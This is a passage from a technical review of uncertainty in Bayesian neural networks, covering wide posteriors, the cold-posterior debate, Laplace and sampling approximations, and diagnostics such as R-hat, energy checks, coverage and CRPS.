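Kobialka and colleagues found the same pattern in ReLU networks, where surplus hidden units can together compute what one unit could. They drew 10 million samples from 10,000 chains for a network with four hidden layers. Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the prior, while many in the first and last layers had distributions that were more concentrated or had several peaks. In two networks of different sizes, the weights were correlated in intricate ways, so the data had shaped the posterior even where the distributions of individual weights stayed close to the prior.

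More data does not always narrow the posterior over the weights either. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, generated data from a network with five hidden units and fitted a network of the same size to between 64 and 16,384 observations. As the data grew, the average prediction converged to the true function, but the total variance of the weights stayed constant. The variance within any one ordering of the hidden units vanished, and all the remaining variance came from differences between orderings. Rügamer proposes counting weight variance as part of epistemic uncertainty. Under that definition, a network can have large epistemic uncertainty and almost no predictive variance, so anyone reporting "large uncertainty" needs to define it.

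### Accurate sampling on clean and corrupted images

A wide posterior over the weights does no harm where the data determine the function. Real data leave some predictions undetermined, and for those only a very accurate sampler can show what the posterior itself predicts. The best-known attempt to sample that accurately is the long HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on film reviews, HMC had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than every other method they compared, including a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

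HMC was also robust to the scale of the prior. A very small prior variance hurt performance, but a large one did little damage, and HMC beat ordinary training at every value tested. A suggested explanation is that large weights make each sampled network very confident, but the average over networks that disagree can still be moderate. On some test images, a single chain alternated between giving the correct class a probability near 1 and near 0. If it spent half its time at each extreme, the variance of that probability would be 0.25, the largest possible, and the averaged prediction would be a reasonable 50%. The predictive variance can therefore be huge even when the average predictions are good.

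Experiments with newer samplers support the result on ordinary test data. Sommer and Rügamer collect comparisons in which sampling matched or beat deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached an average log-likelihood of −0.26 and 91% accuracy with sampling, compared with −0.30 and 90% with an ensemble. But these samplers used minibatches, so their success is weaker evidence about the exact posterior than HMC's.

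HMC performed best on clean test photographs. But when Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, the same HMC samples performed worst of all the methods they compared. When the distortion was strong, even a single ordinary network did better.

### Weights that the training data never constrain

A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), traced this failure to the posterior itself. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every image and have the value zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them cannot affect any training prediction. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior. When noise makes the corner pixels non-zero at test time, the network multiplies them by random draws from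 that prior.

In ordinary training, by contrast, weight decay pushes these unused weights to zero, so they don't pass the noise on to the predictions. Averaging over the posterior therefore gives very different predictions from optimising it, even with the same prior and data.

The effect appears in a small extension of the one-weight network, f(x, d) = w·x + ReLU(v·d), where d is a second input that was zero in all 100 observations. The posterior of v is therefore its prior, with mean 0 and variance 10. The MAP estimate sets v = 0 and predicts about 1 at x = 1 for any d. At x = 1 and d = 1, the exact posterior has a mean prediction of about 2.26 and a variance of about 3.4. The mean rises because ReLU keeps the positive draws of v and sets the negative ones to zero. Without the ReLU, the variance would be 10, but the mean would stay at 1. The follow-up finds linear models largely safe because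 averaging over unconstrained weights widens their predictions without shifting them.

Black pixels are the simplest case of a linear dependency among the inputs. If some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, adding a multiple of the sum's coefficients to a hidden unit's incoming weights and adjusting its bias to compensate leaves every training prediction unchanged. With an independent Gaussian prior, the posterior in that direction equals the prior. Convolutional layers have the same problem when the small patches they process contain such a dependency.

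Izmailov and colleagues checked this on MNIST by projecting the first-layer weights onto the data's principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along directions with almost no variation, the HMC weights followed the prior and the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 least variable directions hurt HMC but barely affected the MAP network. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 most variable directions. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because a generally poor sampler would not be expected to fail only in the predicted directions.

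They then gave the first layer a prior with low variance in the directions where the inputs barely vary. This made the fully connected network on the digits and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 substantially more robust, often enough to compete with ensembles, although the MAP network still did better on low-contrast photographs.

The wide posterior here is therefore real, and longer chains would reproduce it. The problem is the prior, which gives a never-used corner pixel as much potential influence as a pixel in the middle of the digit. An ensemble's better accuracy on such images is not evidence that it approximates the posterior more accurately. Weight decay makes all its members insensitive to the corner pixels, so the ensemble gives almost no uncertainty about inputs on which it has no data.

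### The dispute over cold posteriors

If the posterior is too wide for good predictions, one could narrow it by raising its density to the power 1/T, for a temperature T below 1. The result is called a "cold" posterior. This is equivalent to counting every observation 1/T times and multiplying the prior variance by T. In the one-weight network, T = 0.1 reduces the variance from 0.01 to 0.001 and leaves the mean unchanged. As T approaches zero, the posterior concentrates at the MAP estimate.

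Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that cooling greatly improved the predictions of a CIFAR-10 image classifier and a film review classifier, both sampled with a minibatch method. At T = 1, the standard posterior, the averaged predictions were worse than those of one ordinarily trained network. The image predictions improved markedly once T fell below 0.1 and stayed good down to 0.0001. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Bayes' rule gives no reason for cooling to help if the model is right and the sampler works.

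Wenzel and colleagues' best evidence on whether the sampler caused the cold-posterior effect comes from artificial data. They generated the data from networks drawn from the prior, so the prior and likelihood were correct by construction. HMC and their minibatch sampler agreed closely on these data, and both predicted best at T = 1. Since the effect vanished when the model was correct, they suspected the prior or the likelihood on real data. However, the test used small fully connected networks, and a sampler that works on those may still fail on a deep image classifier.

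The best opposing evidence comes from the same two tasks. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the film reviews at several temperatures, and T = 1 gave the highest accuracy and likelihood. They also reran the original code for the photographs without data augmentation (the random cropping and flipping of training images), and the effect disappeared.

With data augmentation, several altered copies of a photograph carry more information than one copy, but the usual likelihood counts the photograph only once. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes this as undercounting the data, which makes the posterior too wide. If the copies together are worth three independent photographs, a temperature of T = 1/3 gives the likelihood the correct weight. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) proves that tempering can recover the correct posterior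 exactly in simplified settings.

Data augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built augmentation into the model with valid likelihoods, and the effect persisted. Another possible cause is that the model overestimates label noise. The makers of benchmark datasets select images with clear labels, so the labels may be less noisy than the standard classification likelihood implies. In the one-weight network, assuming a noise variance of 1 when the true value is 0.1 makes the posterior variance ten times too large, and setting T = 0.1 corrects it. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), modelling label noise correctly removes only part of the effect.

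An approximation can also inflate uncertainty when the prior, likelihood and data are all sound. Gaussian mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear regression with a standard Gaussian prior, this method's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact posterior's. The method is known for underestimating uncertainty, and it does underestimate the uncertainty in the weights themselves.

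In a linear model with P weights, the usual noise and prior, and 100 observations all at the input whose entries are each 1/√P, the exact predictive variance at that input is 0.01 for every P. The independent Gaussians give 0.02 with two weights and 5.1 with 1,024, and the value approaches the prior's 10 as P grows. The data determine one combination of the weights precisely but each single weight only slightly, and the approximation retains only the information about single weights. In a similar experiment with 1,024 weights, Odgers and colleagues could barely distinguish the approximation's predictions from the prior's.

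Cooling to T = 0.002 would correct the variance at the training input but worsen the underestimate at an orthogonal input of the same length. There, the exact variance is 10 and the approximation gives 5.1, which cooling would reduce to 0.01. Similarly, on real regression data, Odgers and colleagues found that the approximation matched the exact predictions best with T below 1 on familiar inputs and a higher temperature, often above 1, on shifted ones.

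The newest evidence fits this account. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested seven approximate methods on three image datasets without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Cooling helped the independent-Gaussian methods a great deal, had mixed effects on a linearised Laplace approximation, and mattered less for methods that train several interacting networks. Switching between four families of prior made little difference, although Cheng and colleagues note that heavy-tailed priors had reduced the cold posterior effect in earlier work with minibatch samplers. They did not run HMC, so the results apply to approximations and do not show whether cooling the exact posterior would help.

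As of late 2026, Wenzel and colleagues' observation that cooling the posterior improves predictions still holds, but their suspicion that the Bayesian posterior itself predicts poorly has lost most of its support on the two tasks that prompted it. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the likelihood. Nobody has traced it to a single cause, and there probably isn't one, since undercounted data, overestimated noise and a crude approximation would each make cooling help. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) interprets the effect as a sign of underfitting, which is a fair description but doesn't identify the cause.

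The absence of the effect is also weak evidence. *Priors Matter* (2025), on reinforcement learning, cites a proof that tempering does not change predictive performance under certain conditions, including a large sample. The one-weight network illustrates why. Cooling it to T = 0.1 reduces the predictive variance tenfold, but the total variance of a new observation falls only from 1.010 to 1.001, a difference that would be hard to detect on a test set.

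Cooling also does not reliably improve predictions on corrupted inputs. In the original HMC study, cooling made the image classifier considerably more robust to noise. In the follow-up, T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise on the digits but hurt on brightened and striped images, with no significant gain on average.

### Are the variances larger than an ensemble's?

The claim that HMC or Laplace variances far exceed those of deep ensembles has more theoretical than empirical support. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) studies infinitely wide networks, for which the Laplace and ensemble covariances have approximate formulas, and shows that the Laplace covariance is always larger.

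The one-weight network suggests how much smaller an ensemble's variance can be than the posterior variance. Suppose each member of an ensemble starts at a random draw from the prior, and the usual weight penalty applies to its distance from that start. All members fit the same 100 observations, so they reach nearly the same slope, and the variance between them is about 0.00001. The posterior variance is 0.01, a thousand times larger. With ordinary weight decay, which pulls every member towards zero, they would all reach the same slope and the ensemble's variance would be zero.

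The Laplace approximation is exact here, so the thousandfold ratio reflects the first of the three meanings of a large variance, a posterior that really is that wide. The ensemble is narrower because its members differ only in their starting values and are all trained on the same noisy observations. In a direction without data, the members of the first ensemble would keep their starting values, and their variance would equal the posterior variance. Identifying an error from the ratio of Laplace to ensemble variance therefore also requires knowing the posterior variance. It is known for the two-weight network, where the sampled Laplace variance is far too large. This is the second meaning, an approximation wider than the posterior.

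Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly don't address this question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares a two-member ensemble with a last-layer Laplace approximation on a robot-control model with 550 million parameters. The ensemble's uncertainty tracked the robot's success rate much better. But the comparison uses correlations, which would be the same if every uncertainty were a hundred times larger. The Laplace approximation ranked the situations badly, but its variances could have been too large, too small or about right, so the result doesn't establish any of the three meanings.

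*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tests whether an ensemble improves when each member gets its own local posterior. On data like the training data, large enough plain ensembles did as well as or better than ensembles with local posteriors. This could be because the local posteriors have excess variance (the second meaning), or because a large ensemble already covers most of the useful disagreement.

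*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) directly tested the third meaning, variation between runs, by combining HMC runs from ten random starting points in three ways. None of the combinations improved the prediction error or the coverage much over a single run, so the starting point was not a major source of error, at least in that small setting.

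## How can one tell that a variance estimate has failed?

A large variance can come from a wide posterior, a poor approximation or too few draws, and users cannot tell which from the number alone. Every test misses some failures, so users need several. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least compute. For example, if a Laplace approximation fits its own training data badly, users don't need to compare results over ten random seeds to know that it has failed.

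### Testing a Laplace approximation

The cheapest test looks at the average prediction on the training data. The user draws S weight settings from the Laplace Gaussian, runs the original network with each, and measures how far the average output lies from the MAP prediction in units of the noise:

gap = √[(1/N) Σₙ (f̄(xₙ) − f(xₙ, ŵ))²] / σ, with f̄(x) = (1/S) Σₛ f(x, wₛ)

For a classifier, the equivalent is the drop in training accuracy. The MAP network fits the training data, so an average that fits them much worse almost certainly comes from a bad approximation. In the two-weight network, the averages are −4 and 1, a gap of 5. A small gap is less conclusive, since at the rescaled weights (10, 0.1) the gap is only 0.1 although the sampled variance is still three times too large. A classifier can also keep its accuracy while its predictions become less confident, as happened on the waveform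 data, so log-likelihoods are worth comparing too.

The next test takes the ratio of the two Laplace variances, computed from the same Gaussian:

r(x) = V_sampled(x) / V_linearised(x)

The ratio is exactly 1 for a network that is linear in its weights. If it differs from 1 by more than sampling noise, the Gaussian reaches weights where the first-order expansion no longer holds. The ratio is about 5,000 at (1, 1) and 3 at (10, 0.1). It can also fall below 1, because a network with a bounded output has a bounded sampled variance. With 100 draws, the sampling noise in the ratio is about 14% for Gaussian outputs and 37% for the skewed outputs of the two-weight network.

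One can check the linearised variance by averaging it over the training inputs. With the full GGN, this average must equal σ²γ/N, where γ is the number of directions that the data determine. For the two-weight network, that is 1 × 1/100 = 0.01. A diagonal approximation gives 0.02, so it fails the check.

The ratio cannot reveal a fault that changes both variances by the same factor. In the one-weight network, the ratio stays at 1 even if the user assumes the wrong noise variance.

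The eigenvalues λᵢ of the GGN show where the variance at a given input comes from. If cᵢ is the component of J(x) along the i-th eigenvector, the share from weakly curved directions is

share(x) = Σ_{λᵢ<α} cᵢ²/(λᵢ + α) ÷ Σᵢ cᵢ²/(λᵢ + α)

In the one-weight network with the extra hidden unit, this share is zero at x = 1 and 99% at x = 3. A high share means that the reported number mostly reflects the prior, which is not in itself an error. With the exact Hessian, one can also check for negative eigenvalues, which show that training stopped away from a mode. But the spectrum describes the curvature at only one point. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) each have one zero eigenvalue, yet their sampled variances are 50 and 0.03.

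Sweeping the prior precision tests the same dependence without an eigenvalue calculation. The user keeps the trained weights fixed, recomputes the variance for several values of α and measures the slope on logarithmic axes:

s(x) = −d log V(x) / d log α

For the linearised variance, the slope s is near 0 where the data determine the prediction and near 1 where the prior does. A slope near 2 in the sampled variance indicates the second-order excess, which grows as 1/α². In the two-weight network, raising α from 0.1 to 1 cuts the sampled variance from 50 to 0.51, a slope of 2, but changes the linearised variance by less than 1%. Varying α does not reveal mistakes in the likelihood. In the one-weight network, for example, s is almost zero even when the noise variance is wrong.

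The most expensive test is to retrain from several random seeds. Before doing so, the user should redraw the samples around one trained network, to learn how much of the variation is Monte Carlo error. With K retrained networks, there are then two comparisons to make: between the K variances themselves, and between their average and the disagreement of the MAP predictions,

D(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (f(x, ŵₖ) − f̂(x))²

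where f̂(x) is the mean of the K predictions. If the predictions agree but the variances differ, the variance depends on where training happened to stop. If D is much larger than the average variance, a Gaussian around one solution is leaving out other solutions. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence. Training the two-weight network to convergence with weight decay gives a sampled variance of 50 every time.

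### Testing a single chain

The simplest check on a chain is whether it predicts better than linear regression, and many chains do not. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues sampled ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 50 units in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). Only 14% of NUTS chains beat the linear model on a concrete-strength dataset, and 31% on a building-energy dataset. With fixed settings and a short burn-in, at most 3% of HMC chains did. A chain that fails this test can be discarded, though passing it is only weak evidence that the variance is right.

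The acceptance rate is the average of min(1, exp(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the total energy at the end of a trajectory minus the energy at the start. A rate near zero means that the chain mostly repeats the same weights. A chain can also fail while its acceptance rate looks normal. Sommer and colleagues describe samplers that "die" during warm-up, the phase in which NUTS tunes its step size. Acceptance falls almost to zero, and the software shrinks the step size. Acceptance then recovers because tiny steps cause almost no energy error, but the chain stays near its starting point. In one example, most of the chains had died within 100 warm-up steps.

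The energy errors contain more information than the acceptance rate. Once a chain samples the posterior, exp(−ΔH) should average 1 over all proposals, including rejected ones. This is because the starting position and momentum have a density proportional to exp(−H_start), and multiplying exp(−H_start) by exp(−ΔH) gives exp(−H_end). Leapfrog steps preserve volume, so exp(−H_end) has the same integral as exp(−H_start).

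In the two-weight network, this average can reveal that a chain has failed to enter the steep arms of the hyperbola. Some trajectories that start near (1, 1) run into an arm and gain so much energy that they contribute almost nothing to the average. The trajectories that should balance them start inside the arms, where the chain has never been, so the average stays below 1. The test does not reveal the second branch around (−1, −1), because no trajectory gets near it.

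Most software also reports divergences, which are trajectories whose energy error exceeds a large threshold, typically 1,000. Their location is more useful than their number, because a cluster in one part of weight space means that the step size is too large for the curvature there and that the chain probably undersamples that region. If halving the step size removes the divergences and changes the predictive variance, the earlier variance was wrong. A run without divergences is reassuring only about the regions the chain visited. Minibatch samplers do not compute the exact energy, so comparing step sizes has to replace all three energy tests for them.

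The effective sample size shows how precise the estimate is:

ESS = S / (1 + 2 Σₜ ρₜ)

where ρₜ is the correlation between draws t iterations apart. Since the target is a variance, the correlations to use are those of the squared deviations of the prediction from its mean. In a simple Gaussian chain where successive values have correlation 0.9, 1,000 draws are worth about 53 independent draws for the mean and 105 for the variance.

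The effective sample size is hard to interpret when it is computed on individual weights. Sommer and colleagues found low values even in networks with good predictions, with no pattern across chains or layers, and concluded that it is not a good measure of convergence in heavily overparametrised models. It also cannot account for regions that the chain has never entered, so a chain confined to one mode can still have a high effective sample size.

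### Comparing chains with R-hat

R-hat tests whether several chains, started in different places, are sampling the same distribution. For K chains with S draws each of some quantity ψ, such as one weight or one prediction, W is the average of the K within-chain variances, and b is the variance of the K chain means.

If every chain draws independently from a distribution with variance σ², then W averages σ² and b averages σ²/S. The combination

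V̂ = ((S − 1)/S)·W + b

therefore averages σ² as well. If the chains are stuck in different places, b is larger and V̂ exceeds W. R-hat compares the two on the scale of a standard deviation:

R̂ = √(V̂/W)

As an example, suppose two short chains give these values for the slope of the one-weight network:

- chain A: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 (mean 1.0)
- chain B: 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.3 (mean 1.3)

Each chain has a variance of 0.0067, so W = 0.0067. The variance of the two means is 0.045. Then V̂ = 0.75 × 0.0067 + 0.045 = 0.05, and R̂ = √(0.05/0.0067) = 2.7. From either chain alone, one would estimate a standard deviation of 0.08, but comparing the two shows that neither has explored the whole range.

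For long chains, R̂² is close to 1 + b/W, where b is the variance of the chain means and W is the average variance within a chain. A threshold of R̂ = 1.1 therefore allows the means of two chains to differ by up to about 0.65 within-chain standard deviations, and W to be up to 17% below the pooled variance. A threshold of 1.01 reduces these limits to about 0.2 standard deviations and 2%.

The standard version of R-hat splits each chain into halves, so that drift within a chain appears as a difference between its halves, and replaces the draws by their ranks to limit the influence of extreme values. A more serious problem for checking a variance is that the basic formula compares only means. If two chains have the same mean but variances of 0.01 and 0.001, R-hat is 1 even though the variances differ tenfold. Applying the formula to squared deviations from the pooled mean gives about 1.18,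 which reveals the difference.

Whether symmetric copies of a network are a problem also depends on ψ. Suppose one long chain explores the branch of the two-weight network around (1, 1) and another explores the branch around (−1, −1). Their means for w₁ are about 1.48 and −1.48, each with a variance of 1.9, so R-hat is 1.8 for that weight, but it is 1 for the slope w₁w₂. The chains' failure to mix between the branches is therefore harmless if only predictions matter.

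### The R-hat results for large networks

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat in function space and weight space for their long HMC runs. In function space, R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the class probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test images and 98% of those on the film reviews. In weight space, most values were also small, but some were large enough to show that the chains were sampling from different distributions. The researchers concluded that HMC mixes surprisingly well in function space and less well in weight space.

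Statisticians on the forum of Stan, a widely used sampling program, discussed these results in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*. One objection was that 1.1 is lenient, because current recommendations are 1.01, or 1.05 in the documentation of one Stan interface. Even at 1.1, a fair number of predictions failed. The difference between the thresholds may be smaller than it looks, because Izmailov and colleagues describe their statistic as a ratio of variances. If they took no square root, their 1.1 corresponds to about 1.05 on the scale used here.

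The same critic noted that one should expect some large values from short chains and more than 100,000 comparisons. For three chains sampling the same roughly Gaussian quantity, chance alone would put 9% of values above the limit if each chain's 240 draws were equivalent to only 10 to 30 independent draws, depending on the definition. So few is possible, so the 9% could reflect short chains, separate modes or both.

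Another forum member pointed out that small R-hat values in weight space may mean little, because weights with no effect on the output follow the prior and look the same in every chain. Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the HMC study, agreed with much of the criticism and called R-hat "just a screen". A sampler could pass it in weight space by randomly swapping hidden units, which leaves the function unchanged. Hoffman also doubted that anyone had yet drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network.

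Bushnaq argues in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* that the HMC chains did not sample the posterior. Chains can agree in function space without spending the right amount of time in each region of weight space. The HMC chains might jump between regions too quickly and give too much weight to small ones, which would explain why HMC generalised worse than ordinary training.

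The first part of this argument is correct. If the posterior is split 99% to 1% between two groups of networks, four chains with starting points drawn at random from the posterior would all begin in the larger group 96% of the time. If they stay there, R-hat is 1 even though the variance estimate omits the smaller group's contribution.

The other arguments are weaker. Predictions can be correct without good mixing in weight space, as the two branches of the two-weight network show. Rapid jumping would not by itself favour small regions, because the accept-or-reject step keeps the long-run proportions correct. The danger is jumping too rarely. HMC did worse than ordinary training only on corrupted images, where the prior on unused weights explains the failure.

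### Diagnostics by chain and by layer

Sommer and colleagues object to the usual use of R-hat for a different reason: it assumes that each parameter has one identifiable meaning, which symmetric copies violate, and averaging it over a whole network hides differences between layers. In a seven-layer network, chains stayed in separate modes in the first layer but moved much more freely in the deeper layers, though the within-chain variance fell again in the last one. R-hat divides by this variance, so it is smaller in the layers where the chains move most. An average over all weights can therefore suggest convergence even though the chains have not mixed in the first layer.

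They propose computing R-hat within each chain, one layer at a time, by cutting the chain into four equal pieces and treating the pieces as separate chains. A chain that drifts steadily in one direction gets an R-hat of 4.6 when cut into four pieces, compared with 2.6 when cut into two. Well-calibrated networks in their experiments had values close to 1.1 or lower.

In function space, they recommend following each chain's predictive score on held-out data as draws accumulate:

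LPPD_l = (1/M) Σᵢ log[(1/l) Σₛ≤ₗ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, wₛ)]

Here M is the number of held-out observations and l is the number of draws so far. The user stops the chain when the score differs from its recent average by less than a chosen tolerance. In Sommer and colleagues' tests on six regression datasets, most chains' scores levelled off after a few draws, often at different values. They argue that a diagnostic should not penalise these differences, because visiting different modes makes the combined predictions good. Adding chains and draws raised the coverage of their intervals from too low to nearly nominal.

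This is a reasonable criterion for good predictions but not for the posterior variance, because when chains have settled on different functions, their pooled variance depends on where they started. A small R-hat within chains and a large one between them is a sign of this, so the two are most informative together. Neither the within-chain R-hat nor the running score can detect a mode that no chain has found.

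### Checks against outcomes

Held-out data test the complete predictive distribution, including the noise. Let μᵢ be the predicted mean and Uᵢ the predicted total variance for test outcome yᵢ. Coverage is the share of outcomes inside their predicted intervals:

coverage = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ lies in interval i]

Allec and Ziatdinov (2025), in *Active and Transfer Learning with Partially Bayesian Neural Networks*, use 95% intervals and read lower coverage as overconfidence and higher coverage as caution. They note that practitioners usually prefer slightly too much coverage to too little. With 100 test outcomes, the standard error is about two percentage points. (Coverage can also guide how many directions of weight space to treat as uncertain.)

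The negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian prediction is the average of

½ log(2πUᵢ) + (yᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2Uᵢ)

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the observed value, integrated over all possible values. It has the same units as the outcome. For large errors, it grows in proportion to the error, while the log-likelihood penalty grows with the square of the error.

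The following values are for outcomes with true variance 1 and a correct predicted mean.

| Predicted total variance | Coverage of 95% intervals | Increase in negative log-likelihood | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 3.35 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The log-likelihood penalises a variance that is too small much more heavily than one that is too large by the same factor. CRPS does the opposite, so it is better for detecting excess variance.

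All these checks lose power when noise dominates. In the one-weight network, a predictive variance ten times too large raises the total variance, including noise, from 1.01 to 1.10 and the coverage from 95% to 96%. Detecting the difference would take about 2,000 test outcomes. Errors can also cancel in an average. For example, 90% coverage on half the inputs and 100% on the rest gives 95% overall. Calculating coverage separately for inputs with low and high predicted variance would reveal this.

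In synthetic problems, the true function is known, so a researcher can check whether the intervals for the noise-free function contain it. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, did this for networks fitted to 500 noisy points of a wave. HMC made more accurate predictions than a variational method, but its intervals for the function were too narrow. When they trained on the middle of the range and tested on both ends, HMC's coverage fell to almost zero. They suggest poor mixing as a possible cause. Low coverage alone cannot confirm this, because a well-sampled posterior from an unsuitable prior could also have low coverage.

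### Good scores from a bad approximation

A method can score well on held-out data without having found the posterior. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, trained a network with 50 hidden units on a smooth cubic curve, with no data between −1 and 1. They treated a long HMC run as the true posterior and compared ten other methods with it. One of them, probabilistic backpropagation, gave the same mean predictions as HMC but far less uncertainty. Yet its average test log-likelihood was −0.25, better than HMC's −0.42.

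The overconfident approximation scored better because the curve happened to run close to the mean prediction through the gap. The posterior allowed for many other curves there, so it gave the observed one a lower density than the approximation did.

The second regression problem used a curve that suited the network's prior, so the HMC predictions were reasonably calibrated. Even then, one could not tell from the scores which approximation to the posterior was best.

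| Method | Error of the mean | Log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| SGHMC | 1.18 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| SGLD | 0.86 | −3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |

SGHMC had the same coverage as HMC and a better log-likelihood, but its intervals were 46% wider. The extra width compensated for a less accurate mean. Yao and colleagues conclude that such scores do not separate the quality of the model from the quality of the computation. They recommend testing approximations on artificial data for which the exact posterior is known to be well calibrated, so that a bad score indicates a problem with the computation.

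A user with real data can apply this idea by fitting a version of the network small enough for HMC to sample thoroughly, then comparing the faster method's variances with HMC's at each input. Disagreement is a strong warning that the faster method may also fail on the full-size network, though agreement does not guarantee that it will work there.

### Repeating the evaluation on new training data

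The score can be unreliable when the training set is small. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much CRPS changed when they repeated the whole experiment with new data. They used six regression datasets and nine training sizes from 10 to 2,000, and drew 50 training sets at each size. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. The main comparison covered four methods. A single network and an ensemble of five learned the noise variance as a second output, and Monte Carlo dropout and a variational method averaged over random changes to the network. That comparison did not include HMC or the Laplace approximation.

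The variation between runs usually shrank steadily for dropout as the training set grew, but for the single network it could rise sharply at intermediate sizes. The table shows the worst training set size for the single network on three datasets. The typical error is the error of one run's CRPS relative to the average over all 50 runs.

| Dataset | Training size | Typical error of one run | Runs within 10% of the average |
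|---|---|---|---|
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 500 | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Seoul bicycle hire | 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Tetouan electricity use | 20 | 77.3% | 0% |

On Kin8nm, dropout's typical error never exceeded 10%. The single network's average CRPS rose from 0.62 with 100 observations to 0.83 with 500, then fell to 0.27 with 1,000, so adding data temporarily made the predictions worse. The average still peaked at 500 observations when Zhan and colleagues used 20 or 30 repetitions instead of 50.

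The training loss was a suspected cause of the failure. Under the usual Gaussian loss, the gradient for the predicted mean is proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is the predicted noise variance. If the network predicts a large variance for points it fits badly, it almost stops correcting the mean there. A modified loss called β-NLL weakens this effect by multiplying each point's loss by the predicted variance raised to the power β. The exponent used was 0.5, which makes the gradient proportional to 1/σ instead.

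To test the explanation, Zhan and colleagues used R² to measure how closely the variation between runs on Kin8nm followed a smooth power-law decline as the training set grew. R² was 0.158 for the ordinary network. Choosing the best of five or ten restarts raised it to 0.543 and 0.583 respectively, and training four times as long raised it to 0.511. Switching to the β-NLL loss raised it to 0.950, and the peak disappeared. The same switch raised R² from 0.825 to 0.989 on the electricity data and from 0.530 to 0.976 on the bicycle data. This is good evidence that the loss contributes to the instability, though they do not claim to have found the complete mechanism.

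The finding is indirectly relevant to the Laplace approximation, which starts from a trained network and has curvature proportional to 1/σ². An unstable estimate of the noise variance σ² would therefore make the variance of the weights unstable too.

*Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether small experiments can establish which method is better. It compares six methods on five regression datasets, again with 50 training sets at each size, and estimates the probability that one method has a lower average CRPS than another. The table gives this probability for dropout against an ensemble. HMC and the Laplace approximation are again absent.

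| Training size | Kin8nm | Synthetic | Concrete | Energy | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | 1% | 91% | 98% | 13% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 94% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 45% | 2% | not run |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 95% | not run | not run |

The ranking of the methods reverses with training size on two datasets and differs between datasets at the same size. Even when one method is certainly better on average, it can do worse in a single comparison. On the synthetic data with 50 observations, dropout was almost certainly better on average, but it would do better in a new experiment only 72% of the time. Raising that to 80% took at least 200 observations.

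Coverage was unreliable at these sizes. With 50 observations, its standard deviation between training sets was 4.7 percentage points for dropout and 16.9 for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during training. A coverage figure from one small training set is therefore weak evidence about any method, and repeating the fit on resampled data is worth the computation. CRPS varied much less than the negative log-likelihood for every method.

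### From symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled Laplace mean fits the training data much worse than the MAP estimate | The Gaussian extends along flat directions to weights that do not fit | Use the linearised predictive with the same Gaussian |
| The sampled variance falls as 1/α² | Second-order changes in the output along flat directions | Compare with the linearised variance |
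| The linearised variance falls as 1/α | The data do not determine this prediction | Report the dependence on the prior |
| Seeds agree on predictions but not on Laplace variances | Different weight scales, or training that stopped early | Compare weight norms and gradients by layer |
| The exact Hessian has negative eigenvalues | Training stopped away from a mode | Use the GGN or train further |
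| Acceptance is near zero | The step size is too large | Reduce it and restart |
| Acceptance is high but the chain barely moves | The sampler died during warm-up | Compare with a linear model; change the starting point |
| Divergences cluster, or exp(−ΔH) averages below 1 | The chain cannot enter a steep region | Halve the step size and compare variances |
| R-hat is large for weights and near 1 for predictions | Symmetric copies of the same functions | Check squared deviations of predictions too |
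| R-hat for predictions is small within chains but large between them | Chains have settled in different modes | Treat the pooled variance as dependent on the starting points |
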